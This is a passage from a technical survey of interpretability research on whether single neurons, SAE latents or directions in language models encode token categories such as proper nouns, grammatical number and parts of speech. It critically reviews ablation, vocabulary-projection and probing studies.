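
In this model, common and useful features get clean neurons first, even in small networks. If "proper noun" were one such feature, it should have a recurring neuron in GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues describe recurring neurons for plurals and places, but none for proper nouns as a class. This is mild evidence that the models handle names as several narrower features, though it depends on a simplified theory and on which neurons the researchers chose to describe.

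### The JavaScript neuron

Dravid and colleagues' detailed test of one recurring neuron is a good example of held-out evaluation. They had a language model describe neurons in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia from the contexts in the Pile that activated them most. Among the recurring neurons that it described as related to JavaScript, they chose the one with the strongest normalized activations on those contexts. They then tested it on CodeSearchNet, a separate collection of functions in six programming languages. They ranked the functions by the neuron's average activation and took the highest-ranked ones until they had 16 million tokens, the size of the JavaScript portion.

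For comparison, they used the same procedure to choose a non-recurring neuron from the same layer. They also trained a GPT-2 model further on each selection and measured its perplexity (lower is better) on new JavaScript.

| Selected by | F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.06 | 3.59 |
| Non-recurring "JavaScript" neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Recurring JavaScript neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
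| True labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The recurring neuron identified almost exactly the right functions on data that was not used to select it. The non-recurring neuron did little better than random choice, although its top contexts also looked like JavaScript. It fires on a broader range of code, especially web languages such as PHP. This is the clearest case so far of two neurons with similar top examples but very different selectivity.

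The 0.98 is easier to reach on whole functions than on single tokens. A JavaScript function in this collection averages about 275 tokens, so a neuron that separates languages only moderately well at each token could separate whole functions almost perfectly. The researchers also used the true amount of JavaScript to decide how many functions to select. Every negative example was code in one of five other languages, so the test can't show whether the neuron fires on English text about web pages. A single comparison also doesn't establish that recurring neurons are generally this much more selective than others with the same label.

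### What two matching neurons have in common

When a neuron recurs in independently trained models, luck and an arbitrary choice of directions are both poor explanations for it. Neither would produce the same response twice. (The match has to be between independent models. Most of the entity cells in Qwen2.5 kept their top rank after the model was trained further, but the second model started from the first one's weights.)

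Recurrence across models is much weaker evidence for a particular label. Dravid and colleagues treat each neuron's activation as a shared signal plus interference that differs between models. If the signal's variance is s times that of the interference in both models, the correlation between matching neurons in two models is s/(1 + s), which is 0.5 when s = 1 and 0.9 when s = 9. A high correlation means that one shared signal dominates both neurons, provided the interference is independent between models.

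The shared signal can be anything that both models learned from similar text. Two neurons that respond to capital letters, one in each model, would match almost perfectly, and comparing them would not reveal that neither responds to names as such. The assumption that interference is independent between the models can also fail, because both models may mix two subjects in a single neuron if those subjects often occur together in the training data.

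A correlation over millions of ordinary tokens depends mostly on common words, so two neurons can correlate strongly and still respond differently to unusual words. Lowercase and invented names, for example, are too rare to affect the correlation, so researchers would have to test both neurons on them directly.

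## Do category-selective neurons affect what the model predicts?

A neuron can fire only on plural nouns, and appear in every training run, without affecting the model's predictions. Its output weights might be tiny, or later layers might not use its output. To check whether a neuron has an effect, researchers examine its output weights to see which next tokens it should make more or less likely, or change its activation and see what the model then predicts.

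### Reading the output weights

The first method rests on a short derivation by Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. A neuron with activation m and output weights v adds the vector mv to the residual stream x. If the model stopped there and scored every token w with its unembedding vector e_w, the probability of w would be

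p(w) ∝ exp(e_w · x) × exp(m e_w · v)

The neuron therefore multiplies each token's share by exp(m e_w · v) before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. If the activation m is 2, a token with e_w · v = 0.5 has its share multiplied by about 2.7. Since e_w · v doesn't depend on the text, a researcher can rank the whole vocabulary by this value without running the model. The derivation also leaves out the final normalization.

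Geva and colleagues tested whether these rankings are meaningful by having graduate students look for patterns shared by at least four of the 30 tokens that each neuron promotes most. The researchers sampled ten neurons per layer from the 12-layer GPT-2 and from WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 267,744 whole words. The table shows the share of top tokens that fitted a pattern, excluding patterns of punctuation and very common words.

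| Vector projected onto the vocabulary | WikiLM | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights of one neuron | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vector | 22.7% | 16% |
| Output of a whole MLP block | 19.7% | 11.8% |

Single neurons are much easier to interpret than random vectors or whole blocks. One GPT-2 neuron promotes "which", "whose", "whom" and "where", and another promotes "coffee", "tea" and "soda". But most of the top tokens in GPT-2 fit no pattern. Geva and colleagues think they underestimated the share that do, because the annotators had to judge rare words and word fragments without context.

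The baseline matters most for proper nouns. The researchers counted names as a separate class of pattern in WikiLM because names make up so much of its vocabulary. The annotators found no semantic or syntactic patterns in WikiLM's random vectors, so the 22.7% must have been names. A WikiLM neuron with seven names among its 30 most promoted tokens is therefore no more selective for names than a random vector.

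The rankings do predict some effects on the model's output. When Geva and colleagues increased the weight of ten chosen neurons in GPT-2, the toxicity of its text fell by almost half.

### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Gurnee and colleagues applied their automated tests to these vocabulary scores as well as to activations. Besides the prediction and suppression neurons for years, they found suppression neurons for other sets, such as tokens containing an open parenthesis. They also describe partition neurons, which split the vocabulary into two groups, including one that promotes every token that begins with a space and suppresses the rest.

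The shape of the distribution of scores is enough to find these neurons. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the scores after rescaling them to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 3 for a bell curve and much higher when a few tokens have extreme scores. Skew shows which side the extreme scores are on. Prediction neurons have high kurtosis and positive skew, suppression neurons have high kurtosis and negative skew, and partition neurons have high variance.

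Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network, but suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them at the end. This pattern appears in all five medium-sized GPT-2 models and in Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. According to Gurnee and colleagues, late layers first make positive predictions and then correct them. For those layers, this revises Geva and colleagues' earlier conclusion that MLP blocks work mainly by promoting tokens.

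Such a correction would explain why the neurons that suppress years fire most often when a year does come next. Suppose earlier neurons give a year a probability of 80% after phrases like "The company was founded in", but a year follows only 60% of the time. A neuron that fires after these phrases and lowers the score for years by about 1 would bring the probability down to 60%, making the model more accurate. A year would still come next 60% of the time the neuron fires, although years are a tiny fraction of all tokens.

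### Kurtosis depends on the size of the category

In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) tested whether high kurtosis is a general sign that a neuron promotes a single concept. They used neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that Hong and colleagues had linked to particular concepts. The median kurtosis of these neurons was higher than that of 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama, and 95% in OLMo.

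This sign works poorly for large categories. If a neuron raises a share p of the vocabulary by the same amount and leaves every other token alone, its kurtosis is

1 / (p(1 − p)) − 3

| Share of the vocabulary promoted | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 998 |
| 1% | 98 |
| 10% | 8 |
| 20% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1 |

When Gurnee and colleagues compared the skew of prediction and suppression neurons, they kept only neurons with a kurtosis above 10. A neuron that promotes every token in a category equally, and no others, can't reach that value if the category covers more than about 8% of the vocabulary. If the category covers a fifth of the vocabulary, the neuron's kurtosis is almost the same as a bell curve's. Years and parentheses are small categories, but proper nouns may not be. A search based on kurtosis could therefore miss a neuron that promotes names in general, which would look more like a partition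 neuron.

### Several output categories in one neuron

Avrahamy and colleagues' main aim was to split a neuron's weights into parts. Their method, ROTATE, needs no text. It looks for a vector v that points in nearly the same direction as the neuron's weights w but has a higher kurtosis, by minimizing

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v) + 1 − cos(w, v)

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. The method then hides the tokens that v affects most and searches again, 50 times in all. The researchers call the results vocabulary channels. They split 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two layers of Gemma-2-2B.

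On the input side, the researchers assigned each of a neuron's 1,000 strongest examples to the channel it matched best, then removed a channel from the gate weights. Activation fell towards zero on the examples assigned to that channel, while examples assigned to other channels kept nearly their full activation. The drop is partly built in, because the researchers removed the component those examples matched best. The nearly unchanged activation on the other examples is better evidence that the channels are separate.

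One experiment inserted a neuron's output weight vector into a prompt that leads the model to repeat what it is given. Removing one channel from the vector made that channel's tokens 87% to 90% less frequent in the model's answers. The tokens of other channels became 14% to 24% more frequent on average, with wide variation. This shows what the model can extract from the vector, but not how the neuron changes predictions in ordinary text.

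All of a neuron's output channels act whenever it fires, so a neuron that responds to a single, well-defined category could still change the probabilities of several unrelated sets of tokens.

### Effects that the vocabulary doesn't show

Some neurons affect predictions without favouring any tokens. In the last layer of the medium-sized GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron whose weights are the 15th largest in the model, but whose vocabulary scores vary less than any other neuron's. It works through the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by its standard deviation. When the neuron writes a large vector in a direction that the unembedding mostly ignores, the division shrinks everything else. The tokens' scores move closer together and the model becomes less certain, while the order of the tokens hardly changes.

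Other neurons affect predictions through attention. One neuron in layer 4 makes an attention head in the next layer attend to the marker that begins the text. That marker carries almost no information, so this reduces the head's output. A neuron that responds to names could also affect predictions this way, and a list of the tokens it promotes would not show this effect.

### Neurons for rare tokens

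Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, used ablation to look for neurons that affect rare tokens. They studied the last MLP layer of Pythia and GPT-2 models. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average, one neuron at a time, and measured how much the model's prediction error changed in either direction. For test tokens, they took a 25,088-token sample of web text, kept the tokens in the less frequent half of the frequency distribution, and used a spelling check to remove anything that wasn't a valid English word.

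Most neurons had almost no effect. When the researchers ranked them by effect, the middle of the ranking followed a power law, but the neurons at the top had more influence than the power law predicts. In the example they plot, this top group made up 1.7% of the layer. The group developed gradually during training and included neurons that boost rare tokens and neurons that suppress them.

The label "rare-token neuron" refers to a neuron's effect on predictions, not to when it fires. That effect may not be specific to rare tokens, since a neuron that changes the model's overall certainty would affect rare and common tokens alike. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) provides part of the comparison between the two. For common tokens, it found that neurons' influence follows a plain power law, with no extra-influential group.

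Liu and colleagues also claim that rare-token neurons fire together. In their main text, the average cosine similarity between these neurons is about 0.41, compared with 0.03 for random ones. The correlations in their appendix are much smaller, between 0.004 and 0.052, and in two of the three GPT-2 models the boosting neurons are no more correlated than random neurons. Cosine similarity doesn't subtract each neuron's average activation, so two unrelated neurons can look similar if their activations are usually positive. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) found no consistent clustering of rare-token neurons and no attention heads dedicated to them.

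The spelling check probably removed a large share of the names, so these neurons may be less relevant to proper nouns, even though many names are rare tokens.

### Changing tense, number and gender in a translation

Liu and colleagues started from an effect. Bau and colleagues started from a grammatical category and tried to control it. In their English–Spanish LSTM, they first looked for encoder units that predicted a property of the translated word, such as its tense. They then ran the encoder as usual, changed the unit's value at the source word, and let the decoder write the translation. The new value was

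α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

where the μ's are the unit's averages for the two values of the property and β sets the strength. (They define μ₁ as the average for the value they are changing from, so β has to be negative to move the unit the right way.) A change counted as a success if the source word now matched a translated word with the desired property.

| Change | Units changed | Success |
|---|---|---|
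| Past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

Many of the failures with tense were partial successes, in which the translation had no tensed word at that point. This happened in 25% of attempts to turn past into present and 42% of attempts to turn present into past. At the best setting for tense, overall translation quality fell by 2 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Zeroing the 50 units that correlated best across models lowered it by 15 to 20 points.

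Bau and colleagues suggest that number and gender were harder to control because the model spreads them over more units. A simpler explanation for gender is that each Spanish noun has a fixed gender, so the decoder can change the gender only by choosing another noun. In one example, the translation of "parties" in "the interested parties" changed from "partes" to "partidos", which usually means political parties. In many sentences, no suitable synonym exists, so gender would be hard to change regardless of how the model represents it.

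Some of the changes were also extreme. The researchers set the tense units to 10 for Arabic, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese to turn the past tense into the present in their examples. A standard LSTM unit's output lies between −1 and 1, so the decoder never receives such values in normal use. The results show that the decoder can respond to these units, but not how much it relies on them. The number example is more convincing, since a value of 0.125 was enough to turn a plural phrase into a correct singular one.

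### A singular unit and a plural unit

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) has the clearest ablation result for a grammatical category. The researchers used a model that predicts the next word of English text and has two layers of 650 units each. They gave it sentence beginnings such as "the boy near the cars" and checked whether it preferred "greets" to "greet". They then repeated the test with each of the 1,300 units set to zero, one at a time.

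Only two units had an unusually large effect. The table shows the model's accuracy, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Sentence | Intact | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2% | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | 54.2% | – |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | – | 48.0% |
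| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | – | 78.3% |
| the boys near Pat greet | 68.9% | – | 39.9% |

Removing unit 988 worsens the model's performance only when the subject is singular, and removing unit 776 does so only when it is plural. General damage to the model would not produce this pattern. The output weights are also consistent with it, since each unit pushes singular and plural verb forms in opposite directions. The main findings also held in models trained from other random starting points.

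Neither unit mattered in easy sentences such as "the boy greets", so an ablation tested only on those would have suggested that no single unit matters for number. Lakretz and colleagues suspected that the model also stored number elsewhere, so they trained a classifier on all units except these two. The classifier could recover the subject's number for several words, but once a second noun appeared, it gave that noun's number instead. They identified ten further units that encode the number of the most recent noun.

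These two units are important for grammar, but they don't detect plural nouns. At "cars" in "the boy near the cars", the singular unit keeps the value it took at "boy", so it would be a poor detector of the current word's grammatical number. An LSTM needs such a unit because it carries the subject's number forward word by word. A transformer can use attention to access information from the subject directly, so it may have no equivalent.

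The last row also shows that even the intact model often chose the wrong verb after a proper noun, as in "the boys near Pat", and much more often than after a common noun, as in "the boys near the car".

### The next word's part of speech in Llama 3

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, ablated neurons associated with grammatical categories in a much newer model, Llama-3-8B. They defined the categories by the next word, so a "verb neuron" in this study helps the model predict a verb but need not fire on verbs.

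They cut sentences from the British National Corpus at various points and had GPT-4o-mini complete each fragment ten times. They kept a fragment only if the true next word and all ten completions had the same part of speech. This left 2,000 fragments before nouns, 2,000 before verbs, 500 before adjectives and 300 before adverbs. The only tags they mention merging into "noun" are for common nouns, so it is unclear whether proper nouns counted.

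The researchers used half of the fragments to select neurons, with a method called integrated gradients. It raises a neuron from zero to its actual value in ten steps, measures at each step how sensitive the prediction is to the neuron, and multiplies the average sensitivity by the actual value. For a neuron with the value f, the score is

(f / 10) Σ ∂P/∂f, evaluated at f/10, 2f/10, …, f

where P is the probability of the prediction. For f they used the linear half of the gated neuron, not the product that multiplies the output weights.

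For each fragment they kept the top 5% of neurons in every layer, about 700 of 14,336. For each part of speech they then took the 100 neurons per layer that appeared most often in these lists. Finally, they applied a chi-squared test to how often each neuron appeared before nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

The expected counts are those of a neuron with no preference, and the researchers kept neurons with p below 0.05.

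With samples this large, a neuron with only a small preference can pass the test. Suppose a neuron appears in the lists for 375 of 1,000 verb fragments, 295 of 1,000 noun fragments, 80 of 250 adjective fragments and 50 of 150 adverb fragments. Its χ² would be 9.8, above the threshold of 7.8, so it would count as a key neuron even though it appears nearly as often before nouns as before verbs.

Saki Norouzi and colleagues also ran the test on the same fragments they had used to choose the neurons. Some of the 100 most frequent neurons for verbs appeared often before verbs by luck, and those appearances then count as evidence in the test. This makes the p-values too small, but it can't explain the whole result. By the paper's counts for each layer, 5,228 of 6,623 candidates passed, and far fewer would have passed by luck alone.

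### What the classifier and the ablation measured

The researchers used the other half of the fragments for a fresh test. For each layer, they recorded which key neurons were in the top 5% for a fragment and trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to predict the next word's part of speech from that list. They used 80% of these fragments for training and 20% for testing. Always guessing the most common part of speech would be right about 42% of the time.

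| Layers | Accuracy on new fragments |
|---|---|
| First five, average | 0.73 |
| All 32, average | 0.84 |
| Last five, average | 0.92 |
| Last layer alone, 97 neurons | 0.91 |

F1 averaged over the four classes was lower, at 0.76 across all layers, because the two small classes count as much as the large ones.

These scores are less impressive than they look because the classifier's input already contains information about the answer. The input is a list of the neurons that contributed most to the model's prediction, not their activations, and the researchers could calculate it only after the model had made the prediction. If the model predicts "said", the list contains the neurons that pushed towards "said". The connection is most direct in the last layer, where a neuron's sensitivity depends on the unembedding vector of the predicted word. A classifier trained on the raw activations would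 show how much information the neurons carry by themselves.

The ablation avoids this problem. Saki Norouzi and colleagues disabled all 5,228 key neurons, about 1.1% of the total, and counted how often the predicted word's part of speech changed. They repeated this with randomly chosen neurons, matching the number of key neurons in each layer.

| Original prediction | Changed without key neurons | Changed without random neurons |
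|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |

The key neurons clearly matter to the model's predictions, but the experiment doesn't show that they matter because of grammar. The researchers chose them for their large contribution to predictions, while most randomly chosen neurons contribute very little. Disabling the model's most influential neurons would probably change many predictions in every respect, including part of speech.

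A stricter comparison would use the 1,395 candidates that were also influential but failed the chi-squared test. Disabling the verb neurons alone would also help. If they are specific to verbs, the model should stop predicting verbs but still predict nouns as before, as in the crossed pattern that Lakretz and colleagues found.

### Why an ablation may change nothing

Measuring accuracy can miss a neuron's effect when other neurons have the same effect. Suppose three neurons each raise the score of "greet" over "greets" by 2, and nothing else distinguishes the two verbs. Removing one neuron reduces the difference from 6 to 4, but "greet" still scores higher, so accuracy doesn't change.

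| Neurons left | Score difference | Probability of "greet" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 1 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

The model predicts "greet" until all three neurons are removed. A researcher who removed them one at a time and checked only accuracy would conclude that none of them mattered. The score difference is the better measure because it falls by 2 at each step.

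Removing a single neuron from GPT-2 is likely to understate its effect, because Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicate neurons for single words and several prediction neurons for the same set of tokens. They warn that their previous-token neurons add redundant paths, which complicates ablation studies. Suppression neurons may also hide an effect. If a neuron that promotes years is removed, the neurons that suppress years may become less active, leaving the prediction almost unchanged.

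Removing a whole group of similar neurons can reveal effects that don't show up when neurons are removed one at a time. But the researcher has to find the whole group first, and a larger group is more likely to include neurons that do something else. If removing the group still has no effect, the model may not use the information those neurons carry, as Antverg and Belinkov found for many coordinates of BERT.

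### Why a large effect may not be about the category

Suppose switching off one neuron cuts the probability of a name after "My neighbour is called" from 90% to 40%. The neuron might promote names, or anything with a capital letter. Switching it off might also make the model less certain about every prediction. The studies discussed here include interventions on neurons for single entities, but none on a neuron for proper nouns as a class, so these explanations remain untested.

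Different prompts would help distinguish these explanations. After "a classic dish from traditional", the model should predict a capitalized adjective such as "Italian". If the ablation lowers the probability of "Italian" by as much as that of "Maria", the neuron probably has more to do with capital letters than with names. After "the cat sat on the", the model should predict a lowercase common noun, and a large drop in that noun's probability would suggest that the ablation makes the model less certain in general.

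In a text written entirely in lower case, the model should predict names such as "maria" after "my neighbour is called". A neuron that only promotes capitals would not affect that prediction. If switching off a neuron lowered the probability of "maria" but not of "italian" or other words, that would be good evidence that the model uses the neuron to predict names.

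## Is a single neuron the right unit for a token category?

A search for a proper-noun neuron can fail even if the model represents proper nouns well, because the model may spread the category over several neurons. Researchers have therefore looked at other units, including small groups of neurons, SAE latents and directions in the hidden state.

### Early neurons that fire on many unrelated phrases

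A language contains far more common phrases than a layer has neurons, so phrases are a good place to look for neurons that respond to several unrelated things. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found Pythia neurons that respond to two-word terms such as "social security", but these neurons also fired on many other phrases, and all of them had higher recall than precision.

What such a neuron appears to respond to can depend on the sample. In a sample of 300 million tokens, the neuron mentioned earlier that fires on "prime factors" also fired on a wide range of unrelated text. In a separate sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly were of "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe".

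A model can still get a reliable signal for a category by combining unreliable neurons, if the tokens outside the category that activate them differ from neuron to neuron. The table shows how this could work for three invented neurons.

| Phrase | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "social security" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Another trigger of A | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Another trigger of B | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
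| Another trigger of C | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Each neuron fires more strongly on something other than "social security", but any threshold between 8 and 12 on the sum picks out the term. The three real "social security" neurons described earlier behave much like this.

Two-word phrases are good candidates for sharing neurons because only one can end at any position, so the model never has to detect two at once. Proper nouns are less obvious candidates because a token can be a proper noun, the subject of its sentence and the name of a place at the same time. A neuron shared between two of these features would give an ambiguous value when both were present.

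Gurnee and colleagues also argue from the weights that superposition is concentrated in the first quarter of the layers. Their theoretical construction of superposition requires large input weights and strongly negative biases, and the early layers show much more of this combination than the other layers. But the later GPT-2 study found the same combination in neurons that recur across models, and many of those neurons appear to respond to a single word. Large input weights and a negative bias make a neuron fire rarely, regardless of how many different tokens activate it.

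Even polysemantic neurons are better units than arbitrary mixtures of neurons. For the two-word terms, Gurnee and colleagues generated as many random mixtures of a layer's neurons as the layer has neurons, then compared the 50 best mixtures with the 50 best individual neurons. The individual neurons had higher F1 scores on new text. Usually one to five neurons scored well above the rest, but the others in the top 50 still scored highly.

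### What a better score with more neurons means

In the comparison of selection methods described earlier, sparse probes scored better with eight neurons than with one. This is only weak evidence that the typical category is spread over several neurons, because extra inputs help almost any probe. Probes on randomly chosen neurons improved even more.

A more useful check is whether the eight neurons fire together. If the category is in superposition, several of them should fire on the same token, as the three "social security" neurons do. If it is a union of narrower categories, the neurons should mostly fire on different tokens, as those for different kinds of athlete do. For proper nouns, a researcher could check whether "Maria", "Boston" and "Microsoft" activate the same neurons. The check can't distinguish superposition from an intersection, such as living female soccer players, because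 the component neurons of an intersection also fire together.

For the two-word terms, the probe's prediction error fell steadily as Gurnee and colleagues added neurons, then stopped falling. They suggest that the number of neurons at which it stopped might indicate how many the model uses for these terms.

At the other extreme, they looked for neurons that detect false statements. Small sets of neurons did poorly, and accuracy rose with more neurons until it reached 90% at about 1,024. They suspect that even the probe using 1,024 neurons detected the model's response to an unexpected word rather than falsehood.

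### How neurons change as models grow

The seven Pythia models range from 12,288 neurons to 524,288 and learned from the same data in the same order. Gurnee and colleagues describe several patterns across them:

- **Dedicated neurons appear.** Facts about people, and some kinds of context, have a good single neuron only in models above a certain size. This fits the earlier suggestion that models learn the most useful features first.
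- **Neurons split.** When several narrow neurons replace a broad one, as in the earlier example of tokens in all capitals, a one-neuron probe for the broad category scores worse in the larger model.
- **Little changes.** Probes for two-word terms, like those for parts of speech, needed similar numbers of neurons at every size. For some of the simplest spelling features, the smallest models used the fewest neurons.

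Some other features gained or lost a good neuron with no clear relation to size.

Splitting is the researchers' interpretation of the scores. They did not trace a broad neuron in one model to narrow replacements in another, but they propose testing the idea by predicting the broad neuron's activation from the summed activations of a few narrow ones. If splitting happens, it could help explain why recurring neurons appear to become more selective in larger models.

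A selective neuron can also have less effect on predictions in a larger model. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in both the smallest and largest Pythia models that fire throughout French text. Setting the neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. The larger model probably has other neurons that serve a similar function.

### How many SAE latents does a part of speech need?

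A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate features that share neurons, so it might produce a single latent for each part of speech. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama-3-8B, using an English corpus of about 250,000 words with 17 part-of-speech tags. The autoencoder rewrites the 4,096 numbers of the residual stream after a given layer as 131,072 latents, most of which are zero at any one token. The study concentrated on layer 30 of 32.

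For each tag, the researchers trained a probe on all the latents and ranked the latents by their positive weights. They then went down the ranking until 95% of the words with that tag activated at least one of the latents counted so far. Closed classes generally needed fewer latents than open ones, which the researchers attribute mainly to closed classes having fewer word forms.

They repeated the analysis at two earlier layers, with a separate autoencoder for each. The table shows their reported counts for four tags and for all 17 tags together.

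| Tag | Layer 2 | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common nouns | 12 | 38 | 34 |
| Proper nouns | 22 | 47 | 60 |
| Prepositions | 71 | 35 | 16 |
| Subordinating conjunctions | 7 | 51 | 17 |
| All 17 tags, without duplicates | 530 | 501 | 498 |

Bondielli and colleagues conclude that the organization is consistent across layers. The total count is consistent, but the count for prepositions falls by more than three quarters and the count for proper nouns nearly triples. Individual latents can't be matched between layers in this experiment because each autoencoder has its own set.

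Proper nouns needed more latents than common nouns at every layer, although the corpus contains almost three times as many common nouns. At layer 30, no latent stood out in the probe for proper nouns, where the largest weight was 0.77, compared with about 5.5 for determiners. One possible reason is that the researchers measured each word at its first piece, so a name such as "Harvard" might appear only as "Har", before the model has processed the rest.

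The counts are not the smallest possible, because the ranking follows probe weights and several latents near the top may fire on the same words, adding little coverage. A more important limitation is that coverage measures only recall, so a latent that fired on every word would cover any tag by itself.

Two other results show how much the groups overlap. In simple test sentences such as "I see the dog", the groups had an average recall of 0.94 but a precision of only 0.19, partly because some latents fire on the first word of any sentence. On new text from the main corpus, 97% of proper nouns activated at least one proper-noun latent, but the reported overlap scores imply that a typical proper noun activates latents from about 3.6 of the 17 groups, including its own.

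Together, the 498 latents contain most of the information about parts of speech. A classifier that used only these latents tagged 87% to 89% of words correctly, compared with about 24% for the same number of other latents.

It is less clear whether this information goes beyond the identity of each word. When Bondielli and colleagues gave each word a random tag, the probe's accuracy fell from 88% to 54%, and they conclude that word identity plays a minor role. But a probe on the embeddings, which don't depend on the sentence, also reached 88%. Random tags test only whether the probe can memorize an arbitrary list, whereas most English words have one usual tag. The raw hidden state at layer 30 reached 92%, so the model uses some context, and the autoencoder seems to lose part of what context adds.

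### Separating the part of speech from the word

Words such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb, allow a more direct test. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, chose 78 words that occurred at least ten times as each. They studied six models, three from the Pythia family and three trained on roughly the amount of language available to a child. They averaged each word's hidden states separately for its noun and verb uses, then split each average into four parts:

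M(word, class) = μ + α(word) + β(class) + γ(word, class)

Here μ is the overall average, α is what a word has in common across both uses, β is what all nouns or all verbs have in common, and γ is whatever remains. Suppose that one coordinate of the hidden state has these averages:

| | Noun | Verb | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "walk" | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| "play" | 3 | 11 | 7 |
| Average | 2 | 8 | 5 |

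The overall average is 5. The word parts are −2 for "walk" and +2 for "play", and the class parts are −3 for nouns and +3 for verbs. For "play" as a verb, the sum is 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. The actual value is 11, so γ is 1. γ is not zero because the difference between noun and verb is 8 for "play" but 4 for "walk".

In the last layer of the real models, the word accounted for 66% to 85% of the variation among these averages, the class for 4% to 8%, and the combination of the two for 10% to 24%. The class share lies along a single direction because there are only two classes, while the word share can be spread over as many as 77 directions because there are 78 words. The average word direction then has about 1% of the variation, much less than the class direction, so the small class share doesn't mean that the models barely represent class.

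The class direction is almost independent of the words, since removing it left more than 99% of the word part intact. A neuron whose input weights followed this direction could therefore respond to verbs without favouring particular words, at least among the 78 in the test.

But such a neuron would miss some of what the models represent. Houghton and colleagues removed the shared class direction and trained a probe to distinguish a word's noun uses from its verb uses. The probe was right 94% of the time in the largest Pythia model they tested and 90% in the largest of the others, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the difference between "walk" as a noun and "walk" as a verb is therefore specific to "walk".

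The researchers report no accuracy for the shared direction alone, so the experiment doesn't show that this direction is insufficient. They also studied nouns and verbs in hidden states, and didn't test names or MLP neurons. The same method could compare "Rose" and "Mark" as names with "rose" and "mark" as ordinary words.

Some of γ may come from the architecture. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages in which the effects of word and class simply added up. Networks with a ReLU still developed a measurable, though usually very small, combination part in 45% of runs at the largest width, compared with the 5% expected by chance. Purely linear networks cannot develop one.

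### Finding a circuit made of neurons

Arora and colleagues argue for neurons by counting the units a model needs for a particular task. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and sentence beginnings such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". Here, a circuit is a set of units that can do the task while every other unit is held at its average activation.

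To choose the units, they gave each one a score:

score = (activation on the sentence − activation on its counterpart) × gradient

The counterpart is the same sentence with one noun switched between singular and plural, so that the other verb form becomes correct. The gradient measures how much a small change in the unit would affect the difference between the two verbs' scores. The researchers calculated it in a simplified version of the model, in which attention patterns and other nonlinear steps keep the values they have for that sentence. This method, called RelP, needs one gradient calculation, whereas they used ten for integrated gradients, an older method. They averaged each unit's score over 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-scoring units, and tested them in the original model on 40 new pairs.

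They measured success with

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

where m is the average difference between the scores of the correct and incorrect verbs, and "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. If m is 4 in the whole model, 0 with nothing and 3.6 with the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but removes the circuit and keeps everything else. It should be close to zero, because otherwise the rest of the model can do the task too.

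With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons gave nearly perfect values on both measures, about as good as circuits of SAE latents of the same size. (A neuron that matters at two positions in a sentence counts twice.) With integrated gradients, neurons had been somewhat worse than SAE latents, but switching to RelP helped neurons much more than it helped latents. Neurons also came close to SAE latents in two Gemma 2 models.

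The definition of a neuron mattered even more. Circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP's output. Many older studies, including those of BERT, examined coordinates of layer outputs, so their evidence that grammar is widely distributed may not apply to neurons inside the MLP.

### The neurons in the agreement circuit

Arora and colleagues looked at the neurons in a larger circuit of 500 units for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars". The table shows four of them, with the position where each scored highest.

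| Neuron | Position | Score | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12056 in layer 19 | Subject | 0.151 | Negative on English plural subjects, positive on "podem" ("can") in Portuguese |
| 4140 in layer 17 | Subject | 0.112 | Positive on plurals in several languages |
| 11158 in layer 30 | Second noun | 0.516 | Positive on English "it", negative on Russian nouns and pronouns |
| 10537 in layer 29 | Second noun | 0.357 | Positive or negative before forms of "be" in several languages |

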